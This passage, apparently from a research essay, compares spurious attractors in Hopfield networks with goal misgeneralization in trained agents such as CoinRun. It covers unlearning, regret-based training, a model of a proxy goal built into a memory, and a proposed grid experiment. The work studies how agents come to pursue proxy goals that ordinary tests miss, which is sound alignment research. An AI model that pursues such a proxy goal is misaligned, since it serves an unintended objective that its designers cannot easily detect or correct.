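|---|---|---|
| The target's basin covers at least three quarters of the grid | 17.4% | 94% |
| One other attractor covers at least half | 54.1% | 7% |
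| Several basins divide the grid | 24.5% | 24% |
| Other cases | 4.0% | 55% |

These failures occurred on the grids the agents had trained on, after a short training of 500 episodes. An overall success rate would show that the agents sometimes failed, but not the structure of the failures.

The same description works for CoinRun if the state of the system includes the coin's position. A level with the coin in a new place is then a starting state that training never used. But the two cases still differ, because a mixture is always a different state from a stored pattern, and a designer can find it by starting the network from enough random states. In every CoinRun training level, the coin and the end of the level were in practically the same place, so a designer could not have distinguished the two goals with any number of starts in those levels.

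Agents at Dash's spurious fixed points also lack the competence that makes proxy goals worrying. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for agents that keep their abilities in new situations and use them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent stuck against a wall has lost the ability to get where it should go. Dash's maps therefore show a close counterpart of spurious attractors in trained agents, but most of what they show is incompetence.

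A Hopfield network in a spurious state is as passive as a ball at rest in a bowl. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of self-maintaining patterns in a simulated world called Lenia, discusses Francis Heylighen's definition of goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor. Heylighen excludes the ball by requiring that the system be far from equilibrium, as living things are. A Hopfield network with symmetric connections does not meet this requirement because it comes to rest.

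We could still describe the CoinRun agent's run as an attractor with a broad basin, since the agent gets past monsters and reaches the end of the level by different routes from many starting points. But an agent that pursued the coin wherever it was would fit the same description. We can therefore infer from the description that the agent pursues a goal, but not whether that goal is a proxy.

### Weakening without labels

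If spurious attractors were a good model of proxy goals, unlearning would suggest a remedy for those goals. Hopfield and colleagues did not have to identify the spurious states first, because when the stored patterns are random, unlearning weakens the spurious states before it weakens the memories.

Nobody has shown that proxy goals respond in the same way. In a level where the coin is at the wall, seeking the coin and running to the wall produce the same actions, so there is no reason to expect a procedure that weakens those actions to weaken one goal more than the other.

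The 1983 result depends on the patterns being random, and a memory of similar examples loses this advantage. If the network stores three noisy examples of one concept, their majority vote is not a stored pattern but is more robust than any of the examples, so we should not expect unlearning to remove it first. Without labels, such a memory is no easier to correct than an agent with a proxy goal.

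Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out what would be enough to rule out a proxy goal. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do much worse there on the intended goal. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward and in practice stops somewhere near it. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may end with that policy. If 90% of the levels in later use are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, it will lose more than 0.45 on average.

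Their alternative trains the agent on the levels where its regret, the difference between its reward and the best possible reward, is highest. If an agent in a maze ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, a second process keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best by this standard loses no more than 0.01 on average in later use, whatever the mix of levels, as long as those levels were available in training. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the proxy.

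Regret-based training is the nearest equivalent of unlearning for proxy goals. Both methods find the unwanted outcome by running the system, so neither needs a description of it in advance. Regret-based training can search for problem cases without labels, but the correction needs a reliable reward for the intended goal in exactly those levels where the proxy goal leads to different behavior. Unlearning needs much less outside information, because the designer only has to know when to stop.

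### Building a proxy into a memory

A memory of correlated patterns can reproduce the failure in CoinRun more directly. Suppose a large network stores one pattern for each of several levels, with 60% of the neurons encoding the wall's position and 40% encoding the coin's. The codes for different positions are unrelated. The coin was always at the wall, so each wall code occurs with only one coin code. If the network then receives the wall code from level 1 and the coin code from level 2, the cue has an overlap of 0.6 with the first pattern and 0.4 with the second. The network therefore settles on the first pattern and replaces the coin's actual position with the one next to the wall.

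The larger code determines which pattern the network recalls, much as shape outweighed colour in the mazes. But the network has ended in one of its stored patterns, which is a retrieval state by the designer's list. The network fails by recalling that pattern in a situation the pattern doesn't fit.

Concept formation gives an even closer model. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) argues that spurious attractors are crucial for generalizing from unlabelled examples, because a mixture of more examples of the same class lies closer to the pattern behind them. Adding two more examples to the earlier vote of three, for instance, raises its match with the concept from 89.6% to 94.2%. This works because the examples' errors are independent, and adding more examples would not remove an error they all shared.

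Suppose a network stores many examples that copy a concept exactly, except that in most of them the same tenth of the neurons has the wrong values. Let q be the share of examples without this flaw. When the network is exactly on the concept, the correct examples pull the disputed neurons towards their right values with a strength of q. The flawed examples have an overlap of 0.8 with the concept, so they pull the other way with a strength of 0.8 × (1 − q). The concept is stable only if

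q > 0.8 × (1 − q)

which means that at least 44% of the examples must be free of the flaw. Otherwise the network moves to the flawed version.

The flawed attractor has most of the proxy-goal features that ordinary mixtures lack. It comes from a correlation in the data, and adding neurons or more examples of the same kind will not correct it. Tests with cues like the training examples will not reveal it. Unlearning won't single it out, because it is the state that most of the examples support.

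The figure of 44% shows what this model still leaves out. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the levels made a large difference. The Hebb rule weighs examples against each other, so every flawed example counts against the concept. Reward works differently because in the other 98% of levels, seeking the coin earns as much as running to the wall. Those levels don't oppose the intended goal, so the few that separate the two goals can determine which one the agent learns.

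The flawed attractor also differs from the spurious states that the comparison began with. It is close to most of the listed examples, unlike a mixture of unrelated patterns or a spin-glass state. Each change that makes the memory behave more like an agent with a proxy goal also makes its unintended state more like an ordinary memory.

### An experiment on trained agents

An experiment could vary interference and correlation separately in the same agents to test whether the two problems share a cause. Dash's method suits this because it lists every outcome, and Brown and Young's work shows how to vary the training history systematically.

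The agents would move on an 8 by 8 grid that contains a coin and a flag, and would be rewarded only for reaching the coin. Their networks would receive the positions of both. In most training levels the coin and the flag would share a square, which makes the flag a possible proxy. After training, the experimenter would place them on different squares, in each of the 4,032 possible arrangements, and follow the agent from each starting square. Each run would end at the coin, at the flag or somewhere else. Runs that end somewhere else correspond to Dash's spurious fixed points and cycles. Complete maps would require about 258,000 single steps per agent, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly.

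If proxies come from correlation and the other failures from a poor fit, the results should look like this:

| Change | Starts that end at the flag | Starts that end elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| More training levels with the coin and flag apart | Far fewer | Little change |
| A wider network with the same levels | Little change | Fewer |

The comparison with spurious attractors would gain support if widening the network, without adding levels, reduced the number of starts that end at the flag, or if agents sought the flag when their training had never linked it to reward.

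An experimenter could also test unlearning on the agents by running each one from random starts with the coin and flag apart, giving no reward, and slightly reversing the training update for whatever it did. An agent that usually goes to the flag would probably do so less often afterwards, but that alone would mean little, because the procedure weakens whatever behavior is most common. The experiment therefore needs a control group of agents that have learned to seek the coin. If unlearning weakens coin-seeking as quickly as flag-seeking, it does not distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. In a memory with three random patterns, unlearning does weaken the spurious attractors faster than the stored patterns.
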